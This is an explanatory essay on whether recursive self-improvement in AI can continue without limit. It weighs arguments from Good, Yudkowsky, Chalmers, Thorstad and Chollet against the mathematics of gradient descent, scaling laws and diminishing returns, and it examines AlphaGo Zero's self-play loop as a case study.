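# Recursive self-improvement and whether learning algorithms bootstrap progress without limit

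## What does it mean to say that learning bootstraps itself without limit?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system helps make a successor that is itself better at making successors. In artificial intelligence, the phrase usually refers to AI systems that do part of the work of AI research, so that each generation contributes to the next. Some people infer that machine learning, applied to itself, will produce gains forever. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, a newspaper explainer from June 2026, gives the popular version, in which each generation improves the next and the loop "in theory, continues indefinitely". The venture capital firm GV announced in *Recursive Superintelligence* that it had co-led a $650 million investment in a start-up of that name, and wrote of algorithms that "drive endless scientific discovery".

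AI companies disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some count any contribution an AI system makes to improving models, while others mean AI that does the whole job autonomously, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the strict definition: an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable. Under the loose definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, since programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Much of the public argument about whether it "has started" is about which definition to use.

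### How a machine learns

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, predicts how a given text continues. Training means finding good values for the parameters. The standard method, gradient descent, measures the model's error on some examples, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce that error fastest, makes the change, and repeats. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L(θ) is the error, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises most steeply, and η is the size of the step.

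Suppose a toy model has one parameter, w, and its error is (w − 3)². Starting at w = 0 with η = 0.1, the first three steps take w to 0.6, 1.08 and 1.464, and the error falls from 9 to 5.76, 3.69 and 2.36. Each step reduces the error but is smaller than the one before it, and w never gets past 3.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a numerical reward for the result, and training makes the actions that received higher rewards more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Gradient descent is one of a family of step-by-step searches. The simplest is hill climbing, which tries a change and keeps it only if the score rises.

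Recursive descent is a technique for parsing code, or working out the structure of program text, although its name suggests gradient descent applied to itself. A recursive-descent parser has one routine for each rule of the language's grammar, and the routines call one another. For example, when the parser reaches a bracket inside an arithmetic expression, the routine for expressions calls itself on the bracket's contents. The parser does not learn, and it finishes when the text runs out. The argument about self-improvement rests on gradient descent and related methods.

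### From Good's machine to seed AI

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, proposed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes cited as 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

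Good's argument does support a sequence in which every machine is better than the last. People designed the first such machine, and it is better at design than they are, so it should find a design better than its own, provided one exists. The same reasoning applies to its successor. But a sequence like that can flatten out towards a ceiling, as w did on its way to 3, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Good also starts with a machine already beyond every human, so he doesn't explain how a weaker system would learn its way up to that point.

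In the late 1940s, John von Neumann considered a related idea about machines that build other machines. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his view that "complication" has a critical size, below which a machine can only build something simpler than itself and above which the process "can become explosive". He had self-reproduction in mind and never defined complication precisely, but the idea of a threshold between decay and growth has remained part of the subject since.

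Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the version that most later writers use. He called an AI that can improve its own intelligence a "seed AI". *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) divides any improving process into an improver and the content base it works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the content base grows while the improver stays roughly constant. His example is human culture, in which knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, but the brains doing the work have hardly changed. In a strongly self-improving process, such as seed AI, additions to the content base make the improver itself more intelligent.

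By that standard, ordinary training is weak self-improvement at most, because it changes the parameters but leaves the engineers' rule for updating them unchanged. Yudkowsky was also more cautious about bootstrapping than his reputation might suggest. He thought the human programmers would do nearly all the improving early on, and wrote that "we cannot rely on exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". He expected recursive self-improvement to follow once a capable AI existed, and warned against treating it as an easy way to build one.

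### The argument in premises

The inference from learning to limitless progress can be set out in four lines:

1. Learning works by small measured gains: a change stays if it lowers the error or raises the score.
2. AI research is a task, and a machine can learn it as it learns other tasks.
3. A better researcher makes a better learner, which then becomes a better researcher still.
4. Therefore the gains continue without limit.

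The argument depends little on its first premise, which is a fair description of how training works. It depends more on the claims that research is learnable and that better researchers make better learners. It depends just as much on an unlisted assumption that successive gains do not shrink so fast that their total stays below some ceiling.

One premise of the argument is that AI research can be learned. Gradient descent needs an error to reduce, and reinforcement learning needs a reward. Both depend on an evaluator, something that decides whether one version is better than another, such as a game's rules, a test suite, a proof checker or a human judge. Parts of AI research have good evaluators. For example, timing a training run shows whether new code makes it faster. Whether a research question was worth a year of work is much harder to score, and the answer may arrive long after the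 training signal was needed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that systems which train on their own output do well where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and get worse where they are not. So the premise looks strong for some parts of research and weak for the rest. For the argument to hold, either the rest must become learnable too, or progress must be able to continue without it.

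Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science for *Could AI ever build itself?* that computer systems have refined themselves from feedback for decades. He argued that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. This is a stronger objection to the claim that AI could improve itself without people than to the claim that it could do a growing share of the work while humans do the rest.

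The next step is for the better researcher to produce a better learner. A more capable researcher will find improvements that its predecessor missed, but it also faces harder problems, because researchers tend to pick the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that improves itself may then be able to go back and improve some component again, but that this second improvement does not necessarily enable another. An optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, is an example. Running it on its own code produces a faster compiler, but running the faster compiler on its own code gains nothing more, because it applies exactly the same optimizations.

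If humans can, given enough time, build an AI that is their intellectual equal, that AI could presumably build another at the same level. J. S. Hall pointed out in 2007 that it does not follow that either the humans or the AI can improve themselves without limit. He called a capability that does allow unlimited self-improvement "universality", and he left open the possibility that human intelligence falls slightly short of it.

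None of this shows that improvement has a ceiling, or that any ceiling would be near human level. Yudkowsky reasonably argued that if people can write an AI that matches them, it would be odd if that AI, with direct access to its own code, could never do the programming that people had already done. His argument makes some improvement beyond the human starting point plausible, but the claim that improvement continues without limit is much stronger and needs its own support.

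### Endless and gradual are separate claims

The observation that learning moves in small measured steps does not by itself support either of two conclusions people draw from it. One is that improvement never ends. The other is that improvement will be gradual, because no single step is large, so there will be time to see what is coming. Neither conclusion entails the other.

Continued gains do not imply progress without limit. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never reaches 2. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually exceeds any finite number, although it is only about 14 after a million steps. Someone watching the early steps would see steady, positive, shrinking gains in both cases.

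Improvement in small steps can still be fast, because speed depends on how often the steps come as well as how big they are. If each step improves a system by 1 percent, about 70 steps double its performance. That takes nearly six years at one step a month, but about 17 hours at a hundred steps a day.

People in this field have long disagreed about pace. The economist Robin Hanson expects a mostly slow and gradual accumulation of improvements with no sharp change, according to the Alignment Forum's wiki page *recursive self improvement*. Yudkowsky argued the opposite in a 2008 post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to a wiki summary of the post, he thought that a process capable of real progress, once turned on itself, should either "flatline, or FOOM" (his word for a sudden explosive rise), and that progress on anything like a human scale was extremely unlikely. Presumably he reasoned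 that feedback tends either to die out or to run away, so it would take a coincidence to hold it at a human pace. That may be true of some kinds of feedback, but the series that rises slowly to 14 over a million steps neither flatlines nor explodes. The claim that these are the only two likely outcomes therefore needs support from an argument about how the gains behave.

Progress could stop at a ceiling, continue but slow down, or accelerate. Acceleration does not rule out a later ceiling, since a system could improve a thousandfold in a month and then never improve again.

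### What gets better

The term "self-improvement" is also ambiguous about what is being improved. A system may improve an answer by drafting, criticising and revising it. It may improve its own parameters by training on material it has generated. It may improve the program around the model (which engineers call the harness or scaffolding) that supplies instructions, tools and memory and determines when to stop. Or it may carry out the whole research process, proposing hypotheses and running experiments.

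Chen and colleagues classify the work slightly differently. They group revised answers and rewritten harnesses as improvement during deployment, which covers 393 papers. Another 340 papers cover training on self-generated data or rewards, 139 cover automated research, and 60 cover theory, limits and safety. The remaining 318 are about improving the evaluator, which has its own category because every other kind of self-improvement depends on it. The counts show little beyond where researchers are working, because the corpus is a sample and one annotator classified the papers.

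How long an improvement lasts depends on what was changed. A revised answer helps only with the current task. Parameter changes from a training phase carry over to later tasks, and changes to the harness can accumulate indefinitely. Only some of these improvements affect the process that produces the next one, and the argument for unlimited bootstrapping depends on those. A chatbot that improves its own essay, for example, does not become better at building chatbots.

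Chen and colleagues also distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which bears on the meaning of "without limit". In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement, and nothing fixed outside it constrains those changes. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded, usually with automatic scoring and human auditing of the results. Most published evidence about "self-improving AI" therefore concerns something more modest than the phrase suggests.

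### Getting better at improving

Getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving. Yampolskiy (2015) used this difference to classify self-improving software in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, and Zhang and colleagues restate his classification as three levels. Self-modification changes a program's code without necessarily improving it, as some computer viruses do. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement makes the system better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

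Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind offers a definition exact enough to test. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, measures ability by work, meaning counted computation. A chess expert and a novice may find the same move, but the expert finds it with far less calculation, and in Sunehag's terms has a better grasp of the position. The same measure applies when the task is to build a better system. A round of improvement shows positive recursive gain if it meets two conditions:

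- The system really helped to make its successor, so that altering some part of the system would have altered how the successor came about.
- The successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger improvement with the same work and information.

The function w(r, q) gives the least work a system r needs to produce a successor better than itself by an amount q. Improvement takes less work for a successor rₜ₊₁ than for its producer rₜ when w(rₜ₊₁, q) < w(rₜ, q). By this criterion, recursive self-improvement is a chain of such reductions across generations, with the same evaluator and the same way of counting work throughout.

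"Comparable" has to mean relative to the system doing the improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that system A uses 1,000 hours of computing to build B, which is 5 percent better than A. The recursive gain is positive if B can build a system 5 percent better than itself in 900 hours, but absent if B needs 1,100 hours, even though B is still better than A at the benchmark task. Showing that B can reproduce A's level with little computing would not establish a recursive gain, because B is already past that level.

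Positive recursive gain does not by itself produce substantial acceleration. LessWrong's wiki page *recursive self improvement* claims that once an agent can improve its ability to improve itself, each step yields exponentially more improvements than the one before, but this does not follow. Suppose the time needed for a 5 percent improvement falls from 1,000 hours to 900, then 850, then 825, with each saving half the last. Every round satisfies Sunehag's definition, yet the time never drops below 800 hours.

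Sunehag proves a stricter limit for work that comes in whole steps and improvements of a fixed size. A process that starts at w₀ steps can get shorter at most w₀ − 1 times, since each reduction saves at least one step and a successful run takes at least one. A longer chain has to change the improvement itself, for instance by getting a larger one from the same work. The result rules out limitless self-improvement in which the same-sized gain keeps taking less work, but it doesn't limit progress in general.

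What counts as a chain of recursive gains also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. The question has no obvious answer for current AI development, because the model writes code, engineers review it, and outside firms prepare training tasks. Sunehag puts researchers and AI agents inside the same boundary and counts human effort separately from machine computation. An agent that takes over the coding may reduce the researchers' hours per improvement while increasing the total computation. If researchers' hours were the bottleneck, the next model arrives sooner, even if each comparable improvement takes more total work than the last.

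## Does a method that climbs step by step keep climbing?

Hill climbing stops at a local optimum, a point better than every point close to it, even if much better points lie further away. In the same way, a walker in thick fog who only ever steps uphill may end up on top of a foothill. Hill climbing can also fail to make progress on a plateau, where small changes make almost no difference to the score and so don't show which direction leads to improvement. A saddle point is flat at its centre but rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass.

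### What gradient descent guarantees

In training, height stands for the model's error, so the aim is to go down. Suppose the error surface is smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most K per unit of distance. With a step size of η = 1/K, each step lowers the error by at least |∇L(θ)|²/2K. The error can't fall below its lowest possible value, L\*, so all the gains together can't exceed L(θ₀) − L\*, where θ₀ is the starting point. After T steps, the gentlest slope met so far must therefore satisfy

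|∇L|² ≤ 2K(L(θ₀) − L\*) / T

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows, so gradient descent eventually reaches points where the surface is arbitrarily close to flat. Convergence here means only this, and it implies that the gains from further steps shrink towards zero. The proof depends on the error having a lowest value. The flat point may be the lowest point on the surface, a local minimum or a saddle. Real training also estimates the slope from a random batch of examples at each step, which weakens the guarantee to one about averages.

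Very large networks seldom get stuck early in training, probably because most flat points high on the error surface have a way down. A flat point is a local minimum only if the surface curves upward in every direction around it. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, one flat point in four would be a local minimum in a network with two parameters. With a hundred parameters, the chance would be below one in 10³⁰, and large language models have billions. The directions in a real network aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. Flat points that do have a way down, called saddles, can still slow training because the slope near them is tiny. Lower on the surface, fewer downward directions remain and local minima become more common, but there is also less error left to remove.

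In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a similar answer to the worry that a search starting from the human mind might end on a local peak. He argues that the space of possible minds has so many dimensions that a path upward probably exists. Designers can also "hill-leap", or spot a promising design some distance away and go straight to it. The point about dimensions carries over well from neural networks. But gradient descent doesn't hill-leap, so whoever is running the search has to make the leaps.

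### A fixed objective has a best value

Even a search that escapes every trap can't beat the best possible score. A program can't answer more than 100 percent of a test's questions correctly, or play better than perfect chess. The error in predicting text can't fall to zero either, because a sentence that begins "She opened the" could go on in many ways, and no amount of learning reveals which one the writer chose.

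Researchers write this floor into scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's error to the resources used in training it. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large N and D become. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made scaling laws for language models famous in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the form above in 2022 and concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. If N grows while D stays fixed, the error levels off at E + B/D^β, so either input can become a bottleneck.

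When parameters and text grow in the best proportion, the formula reduces to L = E + k/C^γ, where C is the computation spent on training and k and γ are constants. With γ = 0.15, a round illustrative value, a model whose error is 1 unit above the floor E needs 4.4 times the computation to cut that excess to 0.8. Reaching 0.6 multiplies the computation by a further 6.8, reaching 0.4 by another 15, and reaching 0.2 by about another 100, while no amount of computation can eliminate the remaining 0.2.

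Computation has grown fast enough to hide much of this. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates yearly growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. These multiply to about tenfold growth a year, rounded down, in "effective compute", the computation that would be needed for the same results without the better algorithms. In the example, each tenfold increase removes about 29 percent of the remaining excess error, so the error falls by 0.29 in the first year, 0.21 in the second and 0.15 in the third. The total fall never reaches 1, even though effective compute grows exponentially.

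But error at predicting text is not the same as ability. A small fall in error could be the difference between a model that fails partway through a proof and one that finishes it. Genewein and colleagues think capabilities may grow linearly, exponentially, or anywhere in between if effective compute keeps growing exponentially. They report that scaling laws have predicted well over a limited range, eventually followed by a plateau, and that simple scaling laws sometimes break down. The irreducible term therefore supports only the conclusion that error on one fixed objective, measured on one kind of data, can't fall forever.

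The choice of measure can obscure whether a method keeps climbing. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives conditions under which capability would go to infinity in a finite time, but it measures capability by how close a system's errors on a fixed set of benchmarks come to an irreducible floor. A system gets the top score once all its errors reach that floor, so runaway growth would require different benchmarks. A measure can also go to infinity when the underlying ability has a limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of average time between failures. This goes to infinity when a system stops making mistakes, although its reliability has only reached 100 percent.

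Unlimited progress therefore requires a change in the objective, the data or the method. A better method can partly make up for a lack of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that training data can't keep growing exponentially, but argues that software progress consists of getting the same capabilities from less data and less computation. In the scaling law, this means moving to a new curve with better constants. A program may also produce its own data, for example through self-play, where it trains by playing against itself.

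### Shrinking gains do not show a ceiling

Whether shrinking gains add up to a limited total depends on how fast they shrink, which is hard to judge from the first few rounds. If a method's gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, each 80 percent of the last, the total can never pass 50, because 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50. But if the gains are 10, 5, 3.33 and so on, with round n adding 10/n, the total grows without limit, because this is ten times the earlier series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

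| Rounds completed | Total when each gain is 80% of the last | Total when round n adds 10/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 29.3 |
| 30 | 49.9 | 39.9 |
| 83 | just under 50 | 50.02 |
| 12,367 | just under 50 | 100 |

After ten rounds, the method with a ceiling is far ahead, and the unlimited method doesn't overtake it until round 83. The early gains are also misleading, because the unlimited method's gains shrink faster at first. Its second gain is half its first, and its third is two-thirds of its second. The methods differ in the long run because the ratio of each of the unlimited method's gains to the one before keeps rising slowly towards 1.

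The method with the ceiling is the better choice for someone who cares about the next ten rounds. Forethought similarly concludes that, without strong assumptions about how gains depend on capability, returns measured over a finite period can't settle whether growth from AI that improves AI will eventually explode. Such measurements are still evidence, but weaker than a smooth curve suggests.

### Chalmers's proportionality premise

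An argument for endless improvement therefore has to say how large each gain is compared with the last. Chalmers does this more explicitly than Good did. In his argument, AI₁ is the first system more intelligent than its creator, and each system builds the next. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, it can design a system at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the same holds for each later system. Intelligence then grows at least exponentially with the number of generations, increasing a hundredfold within 49 generations.

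Chalmers says the thesis would fail if, for example, a 10 percent increase in intelligence yielded only a 5 percent increase in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. If the gains kept halving, no later system would be more than about 21 percent better than the first creator. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. The other structural obstacles he lists are an upper limit on intelligence near the human level and the possibility that humans can't build anything more intelligent than themselves. He thinks both are unlikely, the first partly because it would be surprising if evolution had happened to arrive at the limit.

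The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach systems far beyond human level. It could also be about a capacity other than intelligence, as long as systems with that capacity can use it to build successors with more of it. Chalmers suggests programming ability. Both points make the thesis more modest, but it still needs evidence.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his argument defines each step as an increase of at least a fixed size, so the increases can't dwindle. That is logically correct, but the argument then depends entirely on the premise that another step of that size is always available, which is what McDermott doubted.

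Chalmers's evidence for the premise is thin. He observes that a modest difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed: Turing designed a computer, and the average person designed "nothing of importance". The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that returns stay high over a long chain of improvements. Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability in this example, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still much worse at designing computers.

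Both criticisms seem right about the evidence, but they don't show that the thesis is false. Restating the thesis in terms of programming ability instead of intelligence would answer the charge of confusion, but someone would then have to show that better programmers build systems that are proportionately better at building programmers. Sunehag's measure, the work a system needs to produce a comparable improvement, could test this one generation at a time.

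### Friction and bottlenecks

François Chollet, who created the Keras machine-learning library, argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems are common and don't lead to runaway growth. For example, manufacturing robots can be used to make better manufacturing robots, and money can be used to make more money. In his view, such systems run into bottlenecks, diminishing returns and reactions from their surroundings, so they "tend to display linear or sigmoidal [S-shaped] improvement". His main example was science, where he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster in 2017 than in 1920.

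In the podcast clip *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet said that you can accelerate any problem-solving process, but that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that a loop of self-improvement produces explosive growth only if it keeps running without losing efficiency, and that added friction can bend the exponential into an early S-curve.

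*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answers Chollet almost line by line. Its most direct argument is that world economic output has grown exponentially as people worked around bottlenecks, which contradicts the claim that no complex system with feedback can grow exponentially. It also objects to Chollet's habit of inferring "a lot" from "some". An AI in a new environment will need some experience before it can act well there, but that doesn't show whether it will need three days or thirty years.

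The economic example refutes the general claim. It is weaker evidence that one method can keep improving itself, because the economy grew with more people, more machines and many successive new technologies. MIRI largely agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames human bureaucracies, but it gives little support for that explanation. Chollet's evidence also has a weakness, because there is no agreed unit for measuring how much physics advanced in fifty years.

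Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can get at most ten times faster, even if the nine-tenths becomes instant. MIRI guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had no faster computers and ran no new physical experiments, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. Friction would then remove 95 percent of the speed-up, even though only about 2 percent of the original work can't be accelerated. Thorstad's illustrative tenth and MIRI's 2 percent imply very different futures, and neither was measured. Both give a one-time speed-up, though, and an intelligence explosion would require the share that can't be accelerated to keep shrinking.

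### Do discoveries run out faster than effort grows?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish go first, and the rest take longer to catch. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same sum produced fewer than one. Because the remaining problems are themselves harder, replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the difficulty, although an AI might cope better with the growing mass of knowledge that slows people down.

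Progress also depends on how much effort goes into research. Thorstad's own example, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), shows this. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, but the doublings continued because the industry put in far more money and labour. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research institute Epoch AI, sets out the conventional economic model, in which progress lasts as long as growing effort offsets the rising difficulty of new ideas. It adds that research may be limited in how much effort it can use at once. Automated research would raise effort as AI improves, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this feedback may be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Whether it is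 depends on the returns to research effort, which have to be measured.

Thorstad also argues that performance has risen much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil-reservoir modelling, where exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains. For chess and Go, at least, whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Forethought points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a player who gains 100 points a year improves linearly in Elo, while the player's odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

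This reply weakens Thorstad's conclusion about games but doesn't refute his argument. It doesn't apply to the weather or oil reservoirs, and the computing required grows exponentially whichever scale one uses. The reply also weakens the position of Chalmers, who concedes that his argument will succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of it. The odds of winning at chess are no better than Elo for judging how well a system designs its successor.

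Physical limits are the least disputed of Thorstad's objections. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and every growth process eventually runs short of energy, materials or room. Chalmers and MIRI accept that limits exist, but reply that if they are far above human ability, AI could still improve a great deal before reaching them. The objection therefore counts against growth without limit but hardly affects how far AI might get.

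Thorstad's remaining objection concerns the burden of proof. He rejects the hypothesis that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence. He uses world population as a cautionary example. A well-known model from 1960 fitted its accelerating growth and projected an infinite population by 2026, whereas the United Nations forecasts he cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example is a good reason to doubt extrapolations of accelerating growth, but not to expect AI progress to stop. His arguments are all consistent with slower growth that continues for decades.

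### One method after another

The most promising answer to all these objections is that progress can come from a series of methods. Each method may follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, but a new one can start climbing as the old one levels off. Genewein and colleagues treat such paradigm shifts as a separate route to more capable AI from scaling up current systems.

A new kind of hardware or algorithm would lift some of the possible ceilings on Forethought's list. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of the same computation. Other limits would remain, because even a perfect reasoner could not work out some things, such as the behaviour of chaotic systems. A chain of improvements might also stop well below any of these ceilings because of flaws in the system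 that started it.

A succession of methods doesn't guarantee a continuing climb, though, because new methods can add less or take longer to arrive, just as the steps within one method can shrink. Suppose the first method adds 50 points before it levels off. If a new method adds another 50 every five years, the total rises without limit at an average of 10 points a year. If each new method adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 100, however many arrive. If every method adds 50 but the wait for the next one doubles each time, from one year to two to four, six methods arrive in the first 63 years and the seventh takes another 64.

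The record so far is encouraging. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, has fallen by about a factor of three a year, which would compound to nearly 60,000 over a decade. They attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes, and less to rare breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. So the S-curves may be small and closely spaced, and gradual improvement can include changes of method. But the number of researchers, their funding and their hardware were growing quickly during this period, so the gains don't show what a fixed amount of effort would have produced. Gradient descent on a fixed network doesn't make these changes of method. People have made most of them so far, and a system improving itself would have to keep finding new ones before its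 current method stops producing gains.

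## How far can a program get on experience it makes for itself?

A program that produces its own training data can't run short of it. Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, has worked best in board games. Its most striking success was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from human games before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and began by playing random moves.

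### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for every possible move, written p, and a forecast of the result, written v. The search uses the network to look ahead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. At each turn the search tries 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and the network evaluates the new positions it reaches.
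2. The search produces its own move probabilities, π, according to how often it explored each move. The program picks its move from these.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The search improves on the network's first guess because it examines what happens after each move. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but the search finds that the move captures a large group and raises the probability to 60 percent. Training then moves the network's own estimate towards 60 percent. In later games the network suggests the move straight away, so the search can look further ahead.

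Gradient descent reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. The first term is the error in predicting the winner, and the second is smallest when p equals π. AlphaGo Zero also used a form of hill climbing, in which a new version replaced the best player so far only if it won 55 percent of their test games.

The first run produced 4.9 million games in about three days. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, produced 29 million games in about 40 days. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

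| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |

The rating climbed smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier research had suggested. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), charts the rating over the 40 days, rising steeply in the first few days and then more slowly. The late gains were still substantial, since a lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master means winning about 87 percent of games.

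When the loop slowed, search was still finding better moves for the network to copy. At the end, the program with search was more than 2,100 points stronger than the network alone. A network of fixed size probably can't learn to pick every good move that a search finds by looking ahead. If so, the slowdown came at least partly from the size of the network, and a larger one would have improved more.

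People also contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength by designing its network. Silver and colleagues compared that network with the older design from AlphaGo Lee, training both on the same games. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so these two design choices may explain a large part of the difference. The contributions of design and self-play don't simply add up, though, because the games used in the comparison came from self-play.

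AlphaGo Zero falls somewhere between what Yudkowsky calls weak and strong self-improvement. The network that learns from the games also helps produce the next ones, so part of the process that improves the program gets better too. But DeepMind set the learning rule and the network's design, and AlphaGo Zero did not change them as a program that edits its own code might.

Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, dropped the 55 percent rule and updated a single network continually. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in under two, and the Go program AlphaGo Lee after eight. The games were generated by 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, so four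 hours' worth would have taken a single chip more than two years.

AlphaZero won 100-game matches against Stockfish (28 wins, 72 draws), Elmo (90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses) and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero (60 wins, 40 losses). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so what one copy learned about chess did not help another play Go.

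### What the rules of a game provide

A program can use the rules of Go to determine who won every game, without error and with almost no computation. AlphaGo Zero's first run needed about 19 results a second for three days. If a person had taken an hour to judge each game, the run would have needed about 2,400 years of full-time work. The rules are also as accurate for a game between two superhuman players as for one between beginners, whereas a human teacher would eventually stop being able to tell which move was better.

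Self-play also gives a program an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Against a far stronger or weaker opponent, a program would lose or win whatever it played, and so learn little about which moves were good. Against itself, it usually has about an even chance, so it can learn more from each result.

Training on human data limited how well a program could play in a way that self-play did not. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It was stronger than the self-taught player at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

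Any fixed objective limits how well a program can do, even if the program has perfect rules to practice with. Experts believe chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly. If they are right, no amount of self-play will produce a program that can beat a perfect opponent, and two very strong programs will mostly draw even if one understands the game better.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

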